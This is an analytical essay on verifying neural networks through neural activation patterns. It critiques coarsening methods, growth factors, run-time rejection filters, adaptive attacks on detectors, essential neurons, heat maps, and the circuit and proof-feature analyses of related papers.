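The point (1, −1) lies on the edge of the finer pattern's region, so any move right or up leaves the region. This makes the first box too small and the growth too large. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a centre in a corner of the region biases the result. Their rule for choosing the centre makes this less likely but can't rule it out. If they apply the rule separately to each pattern, the centre can also move when more training inputs fit the pattern, and the growth estimate then comes from boxes around two different points.

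The box's volume is also not a lower bound on the region's volume. The method changes one coordinate at a time, so it never checks the box's corners. If the region is convex, the method shows only that the shape spanned by the end points of these moves lies inside it. That shape has 1/n! of the box's volume, which is half in two dimensions but about one part in 10³² in 30 dimensions. If the region is not convex, a line can leave it and return, so the binary search may miss the first exit.

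### Putting the growth factors in proportion

With this method, Geng and colleagues estimate that Coarsen enlarged the region by a factor of about 10⁸ for the digit 0, 10⁶ for 1 and 10⁹ for 4, and by about 10⁵ for each breast cancer label. StochCoarsen's factors range from 10² to 10⁶, and OptAdvPrune's are all about 10².

Such numbers are less impressive in a space with many dimensions. If every side of a box grows by a factor r, its volume grows by rⁿ. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a factor of 10⁸ corresponds to

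r = 10^(8/784) ≈ 1.024,

or 2.4% more width per pixel. Doubling the width for every pixel would multiply the volume by about 10²³⁶. The breast cancer data has 30 features, so the smaller factor of 10⁵ corresponds to a much larger change, about 47% more width per feature.

Individual pixels may differ from these averages. Some can probably already take any value from 0 to 1 under the mined pattern, so freeing neurons cannot widen their range. If only 100 of the 784 pixels gained width, their average gain would be about 20%.

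The experiment on the aircraft collision system ACAS Xu has only two dimensions, so the region can be plotted. For the head-on encounter in which the right advice is a weak left turn, the published paper reports that coarsening increased the verified share of the total area from 21.37% to 54.43%. The verified area grew by a factor of only 2.5, but this corresponds to about 60% more width in each dimension, a larger increase than in either of the other experiments.

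The preprint by Geng and colleagues shows a smaller gain for the same kind of encounter, from 26.36% to 32.43% of the weak-left region. Neither version explains the difference. In the preprint, input balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region, separate patterns for the three points covered 7.64%, and a single pattern mined from all three covered 10.61%. Much of the gain over balls therefore came from mining a pattern from many inputs, before any coarsening.

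A large volume is not always an advantage, because most points in the space of 784 grey values look like noise and show no digit. If a region grows by taking in such images, the proof covers more inputs, but the network doesn't need to classify them as a 1. Coverage is the better measure for new images from the same source as the test set, and volume is mainly useful for checking that the region is more than a thin shell around the data.

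### What the proof says about one input

The proof of a verified pattern for the digit 1 guarantees that the network predicts a 1 for every image that fits the pattern, but not that the image actually shows a 1.

Some test images fit a verified pattern for a digit other than their label. The mined patterns for 0, 1 and 4 pass verification at δ = 0.99. In the 2023 counts by Geng and colleagues, one test image of another digit fits the pattern for 0 and three fit the pattern for 4. The proof guarantees that the network's prediction disagrees with the label on all four. The image labelled 7 that reportedly fits the pattern for 1 would be another such case. Some of these labels may be wrong, but the proof doesn't show whether the label or the network is correct.

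The proof also does not guarantee that an image still fits the pattern after a small change. Geng and colleagues (2023) report that a training image of a 1 fits the pattern for 1 but the adversarial example within 0.2 of it does not, which is compatible with the proof. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker can change the prediction by slightly altering pixels still needs a robustness proof for a ball around the image.

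Balls and patterns rely on different assumptions about the true labels. For a ball, we must assume that every image in it shows the same digit as the labelled image at its centre, which is easy to accept when the radius is small.

For a pattern, the corresponding assumption is that every input with these neuron states belongs to the class. This is much harder to check because the region can contain images that look nothing like any training image. Human judgement about similar images is no longer enough to confirm it, because the network's weights determine which inputs share a pattern.

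### The objection that patterns are circular

A specification is normally independent of the program it is used to check. For example, a rule that an aircraft must turn left in a certain situation applies to any controller, including a badly trained one. An activation pattern comes from the network itself, so a critic can object that the proof only checks the network against its own behaviour.

The objection is strongest for a pattern with perfect coverage of the network's predictions. In the four-neuron network, the region of ⟨\*,\*,1,\*⟩ contains exactly the inputs that the network assigns to class 1. The verified statement is then equivalent to "the network predicts class 1 wherever it predicts class 1", which would still be true if the network had learned from wrong labels. Coarsening moves a pattern towards perfect coverage, because freeing a neuron after a proof adds only inputs that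 the network already assigns to the class.

Geng and colleagues chose this dependence deliberately. They propose building specifications "directly on top of, instead of being agnostic to, the learned model" because nobody can write down the right region for images by hand. They also describe the verified pattern for the digit 1 as a candidate machine-checkable definition of that digit. This seems too strong, because the pattern refers to particular neurons in one network. After retraining, the same neurons may respond to something else, and the pattern would have to be mined and verified again.

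One reply to the objection is that the labels still provide an outside check. The researchers mine the pattern from images that people have labelled, and they can measure how often other labelled images that fit the pattern belong to the class. For the three mined patterns that passed verification, 2,500 of the test images that fit had the right label, and the four exceptions above did not. This 99.8% agreement is good evidence for images similar to those in MNIST, but it comes from counting, not from the proof. A fair comparison also needs the network's error rate on all images it assigns to these digits, because an accurate network is rarely wrong even without a pattern.

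The number of images of other digits that fit a pattern matters more for coarsened patterns, since they cover more images. The 2025 paper gives only the share of each class's own images that fit. Freeing neurons can add images of other digits to the region but never remove them. The total can't exceed the number of test images that the network wrongly assigns to the pattern's digit. Future experiments should report how many images of the pattern's own digit fit and how many of other digits do.

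Another reply is to combine the pattern with a small ball around a labelled reference image, where images presumably share the reference image's true label. A proof for the images in the ball that match the pattern then shows that the network classifies them correctly, but it applies only near labelled images.

Specifications can also come from outside the network without anyone writing conditions on pixels. appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* describes a 2022 proposal to use separately trained reference networks to recognise concepts such as "the car is approaching a stop sign". A specification could then require the controller to brake whenever the reference network recognises a stop sign. The reference network can also make mistakes, though not necessarily the same ones as the controller.

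### Rejecting inputs at run time

A pattern can also act as a filter while the network is in use. A program runs the network on an input and compares the neuron states with the predicted class's pattern. If they match, it accepts the prediction. Otherwise it can pass the input to a person or a slower system. The comparison takes very little computation, since the network has already produced the neuron states.

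A rejected input lies in what Geng and colleagues call the unspecified region, where no proof applies, but the prediction may still be correct. In the 2023 counts, a filter using the mined pattern for 0 would have rejected 205 of the 980 test images of a 0, while one using Coarsen's pattern would have rejected 12.

The proof adds little to the decision about any single input, because the program already has the predicted class when it checks the pattern. An unverified pattern could also flag unusual neuron states. The preprint by Geng and colleagues cites work by Anna Lukina and colleagues (2021), who used activation patterns this way to detect inputs from classes absent from the network's training data. But a verified pattern guarantees in advance that the network will give the same class to every input that fits the pattern, including untested inputs.

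Coarsening a pattern used as such a filter makes it reject fewer ordinary images, but may also make it accept more wrong predictions. A pattern that covers everything the network assigns to a class would accept every input the network wrongly assigns to that class. The pattern with the highest coverage is therefore not necessarily the best filter, and anyone building one should measure both kinds of error to choose between the mined pattern and coarser ones.

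### The rejection test on VGG-19

Geng and colleagues tested patterns as a defence against adversarial examples on VGG-19, a large image classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet. They used the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers and five classes with about 1,000 training images each. None of these patterns has been formally verified.

They selected images that the network classified correctly and that fit their class's pattern. For each image, they generated 100 adversarial examples with projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack. None of the examples fit the mined patterns or the coarser ones from OptAdvPrune. The patterns cover about 40% of the training images on average, so the experiment included up to about 200,000 examples if it used all of those images.

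The result is less informative than it seems because OptAdvPrune builds its patterns from the same two attacks, so the patterns automatically reject every adversarial example used to build them. If the test attacked the same training images again, most of the new examples were probably similar to those. The mined patterns' success is not separate evidence, because a finer pattern rejects everything a coarser one does.

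The test also seems to have used the wrong pattern for judging a defence. According to the preprint, the researchers checked each example against "the respective NAPs", apparently those of the original class. If an attack changes a photo of a turtle so that the network predicts a dog, a filter at run time would compare it with the dog pattern, because the true class is unknown. A verified turtle pattern would be certain to reject the photo even without a test, since no input classified as a dog can fit it. For the unverified patterns on VGG-19, the experiment shows that these attacks produced no counterexample, but not that the filter would have stopped them.

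The patterns also reject most ordinary photos of their own class. The table gives the share of test images that fit the patterns, including those from Gradient_Search, which the paper does not mention when describing the rejection test.

| Class | Mined pattern | OptAdvPrune | Gradient_Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | 39.42% | 39.42% | 53.30% |
| Labrador retriever | 39.61% | 41.28% | 87.01% |
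| Acorn squash | 29.23% | 25.68% | 52.40% |
| Confectionery | 33.84% | 23.07% | 44.23% |
| Stone wall | 31.54% | 39.61% | 54.90% |

Some of these figures must be wrong, since OptAdvPrune cannot reduce coverage, but the table shows a drop for acorn squash and confectionery. Even with the mined patterns, a filter would reject 60% to 71% of genuine images from these classes.

### Attacks that imitate a pattern

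An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. To get past the filter, it must alter an image so that the network gives it the wrong class and the image also fits that class's pattern. The attacks on VGG-19 did not have this combined goal, and none of the experiments on minimal patterns includes an adaptive attack. Researchers have, however, run adaptive attacks on other detectors that examine a network's internal values.

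The detector in *SafetyNet* (2017) is the closest forerunner. It also used VGG-19, and it rejected inputs that triggered unusual activation patterns in the network's late ReLUs, on the hypothesis that attacks produce different patterns from natural images. The paper reports that it was very difficult to find a misclassified image that passed the detector.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined another detector that reads a network's inner layers. It caught 99% of simple attacks but failed completely against an attack designed to evade it. Philip Sperl and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise adversarial examples from neuron activations, and wrote in *DLA* (2019) that they "optimistically assume" it will also stop future, unknown attacks.

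Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. With pixel changes of at most 0.01, their attack succeeded against Sperl's detector 83% of the time, compared with at most 13% for earlier attacks. At the more usual limit of 8/255, it always succeeded. In these tests, the detector was allowed to reject 5% of ordinary images. When it could reject half of them, the attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time at the larger limit. They also raised the success rate from 2% to 100% against a detector that compares neuron activations with stored signatures.

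Detectors based on class scores have similar problems. In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), an adaptive attack reduced the detection rate to 1.7%, and repeatedly retraining the detector against the attack did not help.

The detector in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) provides some evidence to the contrary. It follows how an input's representation changes from layer to layer, and its detection rate fell only from almost 100% to about 85% under adaptive attacks. But the same researchers designed both the detector and the attacks, and they acknowledge that attacking the network and the detector together remains difficult, so a better attack might lower the rate further.

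Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) provide the most direct evidence on imitation in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They altered photos so that the network's internal values resembled those it produced for a chosen photo from another class. No colour value changed by more than 10 out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. On 100 random pairs of photos, the network gave the altered photo the class of the chosen one in 95% of cases. In a late, fully connected layer, the altered photo and the chosen one had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images in 71% of tested pairs.

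This also weakens the assumption that inputs with similar internal states show the same thing. But Sabour and colleagues matched the neurons' values, not their on and off states. A neuron with a value close to zero can change state after a tiny change in value, so an image could closely match the chosen image's values and still violate one of several hundred constraints. An attacker could target the constraints directly, but this has not been tested against minimal patterns.

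*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the features of real images and ordinary adversarial images in a network's last convolutional layer. The adversarial images were far from real images of their original class, and most were closer to the target class than the original and target classes usually are to each other. This helps explain why the original class's pattern rejects them, and suggests that the target class's pattern might accept some of them.

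For a network small enough to verify, a proof could answer the question for a given image. Suppose x is an image of class k, and every class has a verified pattern. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε can get a wrong prediction past the filter only if, for some other class j, the set

B(x, ε) ∩ R(Pⱼ)

contains an input. If a verifier proves that this set is empty for every j ≠ k, the program will either predict k or reject the input, whatever the attacker does within the ball. The pattern Pⱼ fixes the states of many neurons, so these checks should be easier than an ordinary robustness proof for the same ball. The proof may also exist when the ball itself contains adversarial examples, as long as none of them fits its predicted class's pattern.

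Such a proof again covers only the neighbourhood of one image. It also becomes harder to obtain as the patterns get coarser, because each freed neuron can give the attacker more inputs to choose from. Geng and colleagues have not reported this check for their mined or minimal patterns. It would be a natural next experiment on the MNIST network, since the patterns for 0, 1 and 4 already have proofs.

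## Which neurons matter for robustness

A short list of constrained neurons may also show which parts of a network make its predictions reliable. Geng and colleagues give this as a second reason, besides coverage, to look for minimal patterns. They describe the result as verified causal links between neurons and predictions. Whether that is accurate depends on what it means for a neuron to matter.

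### Two meanings of "essential"

In words, the 2025 paper defines an essential neuron as one that no minimal pattern can leave free. The formula in the same definition collects every neuron that at least one minimal pattern constrains:

E = { i : Pᵢ is 0 or 1 in some minimal pattern P }.

The two definitions lead to different results for the four-neuron network. Starting from ⟨1,0,1,0⟩, its minimal patterns for class 1 are ⟨\*,\*,1,\*⟩ and ⟨1,0,\*,\*⟩. No neuron is constrained in both patterns, so no neuron is essential under the definition in words. Under the formula, a, b and c are essential and d is not.

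The paper uses "essential" in both senses. Its claim that E has at least as many members as the largest minimal pattern is true only for the formula. But it also calls a neuron essential because freeing that neuron alone admits an adversarial example, which fits the definition in words. Neurons that meet the definition in words are indispensable, while those that some minimal patterns constrain and others leave free are replaceable.

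Geng and colleagues say in a preprint version that knowing the set of essential neurons would make the minimal pattern problem trivial to solve. This is true if there is only one minimal pattern, since the two definitions then agree. In the four-neuron network, neither definition's set solves the problem. The empty set gives the pattern with no constraints, which fails verification, while the set of a, b and c gives ⟨1,0,1,\*⟩, which passes verification but is not minimal.

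The preprint also lists conditions that an essential neuron must meet. One is that if the pattern requires a neuron to be on, the network must predict the right class whenever that neuron is on. This is too strict over the whole input space. The pattern ⟨1,0,\*,\*⟩ is minimal and constrains a, yet a is also on for (4, 3), an input of class 2. The condition is correct if it covers only inputs that satisfy the pattern's other constraints. Here the pattern also requires b to be off, and every input that turns a on while b is off belongs to class 1.

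### Testing whether a neuron is indispensable

If the mined pattern verifies, one verifier call per neuron determines whether that neuron is indispensable, unless the call times out. The call frees only that neuron and leaves all the others constrained. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the neuron is indispensable, because by monotonicity every coarser pattern that frees it also fails. If the verifier finds a proof, the neuron is not indispensable, because Coarsen can continue from the new pattern and reach a minimal pattern that leaves the neuron free.

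In the four-neuron network, all four tests end in a proof, so no neuron is indispensable.

A failed test during Coarsen shows the same thing only for the first neuron tested. By the time Coarsen tests later neurons, it may have freed others that could have taken their place. When it tests neurons in the order a, b, c, d, Coarsen keeps c only because it has already freed a and b.

Successful tests are more informative than failed ones, because any neuron that is free in a verified pattern is not indispensable. Only neurons constrained in every known verified pattern still need a test. For the digit 0, Coarsen's result reduces the list from 751 neurons to 480, and a second run in the reverse order could shorten it further. On the four-neuron network, the orders a, b, c, d and d, c, b, a give the two minimal patterns, which share no constrained neurons, so no separate tests are needed. The tests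 are also independent of each other, so they can run in parallel on many computers.

Showing that a neuron belongs to some minimal pattern is easier than showing that it belongs to none. If no timeouts affected the other neurons, each neuron that Coarsen keeps because of a counterexample is in the minimal pattern it returns. Ruling a neuron out of every minimal pattern is harder because one run tests the neurons in only one order. A neuron is in some minimal pattern if and only if it is in a disagreement set that contains no smaller disagreement set. The neuron d is in no minimal pattern, because {b, c, d} contains the smaller disagreement set {b, c}, and the only other disagreement set that includes d also contains a smaller one.

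### What the pattern sizes show

For label 0 of the breast cancer network, Coarsen kept 31 of the mined pattern's 102 constrained neurons (30%), which is 24% of all hidden neurons. For the digit 0, it kept 480 of 751 (64%), which is 47% of all hidden neurons. In both cases, the remaining constraints are enough for a proof.

These experiments don't establish that robustness depends on more of the MNIST network. They used different agreement thresholds, so the mined patterns are not comparable starting points. The MNIST pattern also has to rule out nine other classes instead of one, and some of the 480 neurons may have stayed only because the verifier timed out.

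The sizes also come from one minimal pattern per class. Neither version of the paper reports running Coarsen in different orders, so there is no direct measure of how much the list of neurons would change with the order.

For label 0, OptAdvPrune's pattern of 61 neurons verified at the first attempt and, according to the published paper, contains 25 of the 31 neurons that Coarsen kept. If so, the other six are not essential, because a verified pattern leaves them free, and coarsening the 61-neuron pattern would produce a second minimal pattern without them. However, the longer version by Geng and colleagues gives the size of OptAdvPrune's pattern as 43 neurons in its text and 61 in its table, and 43 is the size reported elsewhere for Gradient_Search's pattern, which was not verified. If the count of 25 belongs to Gradient_Search's pattern, the conclusion about the six neurons does not follow.

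For the digit 0, the two meanings of "essential" probably give very different counts. If timeouts had no effect, at least 480 neurons are essential under the formula, because Coarsen's minimal pattern constrains that many. But StochCoarsen made so few calls that it's unlikely many more than 30 neurons are indispensable. If so, most of the neurons Coarsen kept are replaceable, and processing the neurons in a different order could have produced a different list.

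Running Coarsen in many random orders would show how often each neuron stays constrained, which is more informative than a single list. Over all 24 orders for the four-neuron network, c stays constrained in 16, a and b in 8 each, and d in none. A neuron that stays constrained in every run may be indispensable, and the direct test can confirm it.

### A constrained neuron may have no effect on the output

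Freeing a neuron removes a condition on the inputs, but the neuron stays in the network. The pattern ⟨\*,\*,1,\*⟩ leaves a free, but c still depends on a. If a's output were set to zero, c could never switch on, and the network would never predict class 1.

A neuron can also appear in a minimal pattern without affecting any prediction. Suppose the second layer had a fifth neuron, e, with the same incoming weights as c but no connection to the output, so that deleting e would not change any prediction. Because e would be on exactly when c is on, the pattern that constrains only e to be on would be verified for class 1, and it would be minimal.

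Patterns often require some neurons to be off. These neurons already output zero on every input that fits the pattern, so deleting them changes nothing for those inputs. Requiring them to be off still helps the proof because it excludes inputs that would turn them on. The papers do not report how many of their constraints require a neuron to be off.

The claim about causal links is too strong. A proof shows that certain neuron states imply the prediction, and a counterexample shows that this implication fails if one constraint is dropped from the pattern and the others are kept. Neither shows what would happen if someone changed a neuron's output, which is what a causal effect usually means.

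### Pattern sizes on VGG-19

The table shows how many of the 8,192 neurons in VGG-19's fully connected layers the patterns constrain. Geng and colleagues estimated these patterns without proofs.

| Class | Mined pattern | OptAdvPrune | Freed by OptAdvPrune | Gradient_Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | 1,978 | 1,863 | 5.8% | 611 |
| Labrador retriever | 691 | 661 | 4.3% | 572 |
| Acorn squash | 1,003 | 823 | 17.9% | 301 |
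| Confectionery | 878 | 845 | 3.8% | 256 |
| Stone wall | 971 | 865 | 10.9% | 260 |

Before pruning, the mined patterns constrain only 8% to 24% of the 8,192 neurons. OptAdvPrune removes few of these constraints, keeping about 90% or more of them for four of the five classes. Almost every constrained neuron must therefore have switched state in at least one adversarial example, but this is little evidence of which neurons a proof would need.

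Gradient_Search gives much smaller patterns for every class except the Labrador retriever. The published paper lists the sizes of these patterns without explaining the method, and neither version tests the patterns further.

### Heat maps as evidence

To argue that the estimated patterns are meaningful, Geng and colleagues turned to Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contribute to a class score. It starts from the last convolutional layer, where each filter k produces a grid of values Aₖ. The method first computes how strongly the class score y responds to each filter, by averaging the derivative over all positions in the grid:

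αₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions (i, j).

The heat map then adds up the grids with these weights and keeps only positive values:

H(i, j) = σ(∑ₖ αₖAₖ(i, j)).

In the fully connected layers, Geng and colleagues masked every neuron that the pattern does not constrain, then recomputed the derivatives and redrew the map. Maps for the mined pattern and the OptAdvPrune pattern of the image's own class looked almost the same as the original, while maps for another class's pattern highlighted different regions. Geng and colleagues take the similarity as support for the patterns' robustness and the difference as a sign that the patterns of different classes do not overlap.

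Some of the similarity between the maps follows from the method. The convolutional layers come before the masked neurons, so the grids Aₖ stay the same and only the weights on them can change. The mined and OptAdvPrune patterns also share most of their neurons, so their maps would probably look alike even if OptAdvPrune had freed the wrong neurons.

A ReLU passes on no derivative when it is off, so neurons that are off for the image usually don't affect the map, which depends mainly on the pattern's "on" neurons. A useful control would be to keep the same number of neurons as the pattern does, chosen at random from those that are on for the image. If the resulting maps also resembled the original, the similarity would not be specific to the pattern. The paper reports no such control and no numerical measure of similarity. It reports that the maps passed sanity checks from earlier research,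 but those checks test whether a heat map reflects what the network has learned, not whether a particular set of neurons makes the network robust.

Even with good controls, the heat maps could not replace a proof. Each map describes the network's response to a single image, while robustness concerns every input in the pattern region. A pattern could preserve the heat map of every test image and still allow a misclassified input.

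The maps for other classes are also weak evidence that the regions are disjoint, because two patterns that constrain different neurons can produce different maps even if many inputs fit both. A more direct check would be to look for neurons that one pattern requires to be on and the other requires to be off. Such conflicts might well exist, since each class has hundreds of constrained neurons.

The heat maps are therefore weak evidence about robustness. They suggest that the pattern's neurons contribute much to the class score on the images shown, which is a reason to study these neurons further.

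Hadad and colleagues use the same kind of heat map more cautiously, on parts of a network that a verifier had already checked. They compare an image of a roundabout sign with an adversarial version in which no input value changes by more than 0.001. One part of the network, with 26 filters, had been proved robust, and its heat map stayed almost the same on both images. Another part, with 35 filters, was not robust, and its heat map shifted. This is consistent with heat maps reflecting robustness, but it is a single selected example that they present only as an informal illustration.

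### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad and colleagues study circuits, the parts of a network that remain after other components are removed, and ask which components can be removed without changing the output much. In their main experiments, they set the output of every removed component to zero. A circuit passes if, for every image in small balls around three images of the same class, its score for the correct class stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's score. To check this, they join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs.

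The table compares the average circuit sizes from two versions of the same greedy search. One version checks that the circuit stays within the tolerance on the three images only, and the other requires a proof that it does so throughout the balls around them. The fourth column gives the share of sampled circuits that matched the network throughout the balls, excluding those whose check timed out.

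| Data | Components | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that match | Proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper counts 31 neurons in the MNIST network, but its layers have 13, 11 and 10, and the percentages in the appendix also match a total of 34.)

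In each case, adding a few components turns a circuit that usually fails into one with a proof. Checking only the sample images makes the network look slightly simpler than it is.

The number of components needed also depends on the radius of the balls. On MNIST, the proved circuits grow from 14.5 neurons at radius 0.005 to 28.75 at radius 0.05, which is 85% of the network. The sampled circuits stay at about 12.6 neurons, and at the larger radius none of them match. The proved circuits contain almost all the neurons of the sampled ones, so they look like a common core with additions for robustness. But both searches go through the components from the last layer to the first, which may account for some of the overlap.

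The condition on the output matters just as much. The MNIST circuits need 12 neurons on average if the correct class only has to keep half its original lead over the runner-up, and 28 if all ten scores must stay within 4 of their original values. There is therefore no single list of important neurons, even for one network and one set of images.

Setting a removed component to zero may give it a value that it never outputs on real images. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues instead let the removed components take any combination of values that they produce on a single input in a ball, while the circuit runs on a fixed image. With a tolerance of 0.1, the proved CIFAR-10 circuits keep 65.6 of the 72 filters. Circuits found by setting components to zero are almost the same size, but only 46% of them pass this test.

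In a separate experiment on 50 MNIST images, Hadad and colleagues combined both kinds of requirement and used blocking sets to compute lower bounds on circuit size. Some of the greedy circuits matched the bound, so they were as small as possible.

For a CIFAR-10 photo of a bird, the proved circuit has one first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacks. Much of the adversarial change lies below the bird, and only this one of the proved circuit's four first-layer filters responds strongly and positively there. The filter may help stabilise the output, but the researchers did not test this by removing it alone.

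### Features that a robustness proof needs

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, look only at the last hidden layer. For a given input ball, a verifier computes an interval for each neuron in this layer that contains every value the neuron can take. They call these intervals proof features. They remove a proof feature by setting its neuron's outgoing weights to zero, then check whether the verifier can still prove robustness.

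Their search ranks the neurons by how much each could change the margin. If w is the neuron's weight in the margin and its interval runs from l to u, the score is

|w| · max(|l|, |u|).

The search keeps the top half of the neurons and tries to remove the rest at once, then repeats this on the neurons still undecided. The number of verifier calls grows logarithmically with the layer's size, but the result may not be the smallest possible set.

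Banerjee and colleagues tested 500 images on each of several networks. The table shows how many features the proofs needed on average, with medians in brackets, at a radius of 0.02 for MNIST and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST: neurons in layer | MNIST: needed | CIFAR-10: neurons in layer | CIFAR-10: needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 | 2.2 (2) | 100 | 10.4 (7) |
| On adversarial examples | 1,000 | 5.6 (3) | 100 | 8.0 (3) |
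| For easy verification | 128 | 5.8 (4) | 256 | 5.3 (3) |
| Both combined | 250 | 7.4 (6) | 250 | 9.1 (4) |

A handful of features is usually enough for a robustness proof, whatever the training method. The differences between methods are hard to interpret because the networks have different designs and the averages include only images with a proof. On MNIST, 297 of the 500 images had a proof for the standard network, compared with 482 for the network trained for easy verification.

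To see what these features respond to, Banerjee and colleagues mapped the derivative of the top feature with respect to each pixel, averaged over 100 random images from the ball. In the standard networks, the feature depended partly on the background, which they regard as spurious. Training on adversarial examples reduced this dependence. Training for easy verification removed most of it, but also removed the dependence on some of the object's pixels. The combined method gave the maps they found easiest to understand.

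This comparison relies on looking at selected images, and the background of a handwritten digit is sometimes relevant. A 3 differs from an 8 partly because it has no ink in some places where an 8 does. A proof for a 3 may need to depend on those pixels, so a cleaner map does not always mean a better reason for the prediction.

The features also depend on the verifier, since each tool computes its own intervals. Banerjee and colleagues compared two tools on statements that both could prove, excluding the standard networks. For every network compared, the two tools gave the same top feature in at least 97.9% of cases and the same full set in 82% to 97%. So the choice of tool had little effect, at least for these two fairly similar methods.

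### Whether the accounts agree

The three kinds of analysis can give different answers for the same network. The table shows their results for class 1 in the four-neuron network. The circuit and the proof features are computed for inputs in a ball of radius 0.1 around (1, −1), where the circuit must keep y₁ within 0.1 of its original value.

| Analysis | What stays the same | What changes | Neurons it keeps |
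|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pattern, all inputs | the network | the set of inputs | c, or a and b |
| Minimal pattern within the ball | the network | the part of the ball covered | none |
| Circuit | the ball | removed neurons output zero | a and c |
| Proof features | the ball and the first layer | removed neurons lose their outgoing weights | c |

Within the ball, the pattern needs no constraints because the network classifies every input there correctly. The circuit still needs a and c to compute the score, but not b, which changes the score by at most 0.04 in this ball. The proof features include c but not a, because the method leaves the first layer intact.

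All the analyses leave out d, which is always off when the network predicts class 1. They disagree about the other neurons, but none of them is wrong, since a neuron can matter either because constraining it excludes wrong inputs or because it helps compute the score.

The published findings are compatible, but they don't show how much the neurons identified by the three analyses would overlap on a real network, because each paper uses different networks and regions. The proofs that Banerjee and colleagues study need only a few neurons in one layer, but they cover small balls. The circuits of Hadad and colleagues grow as the balls get larger. The MNIST patterns cover every possible image that fits them and constrain about half of the hidden neurons.

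A minimal pattern gives neuron states to check while the network is running. Removing parts of the network, or finding which parts produce a prediction, requires a circuit, because a minimal pattern may not constrain a neuron that the network needs.
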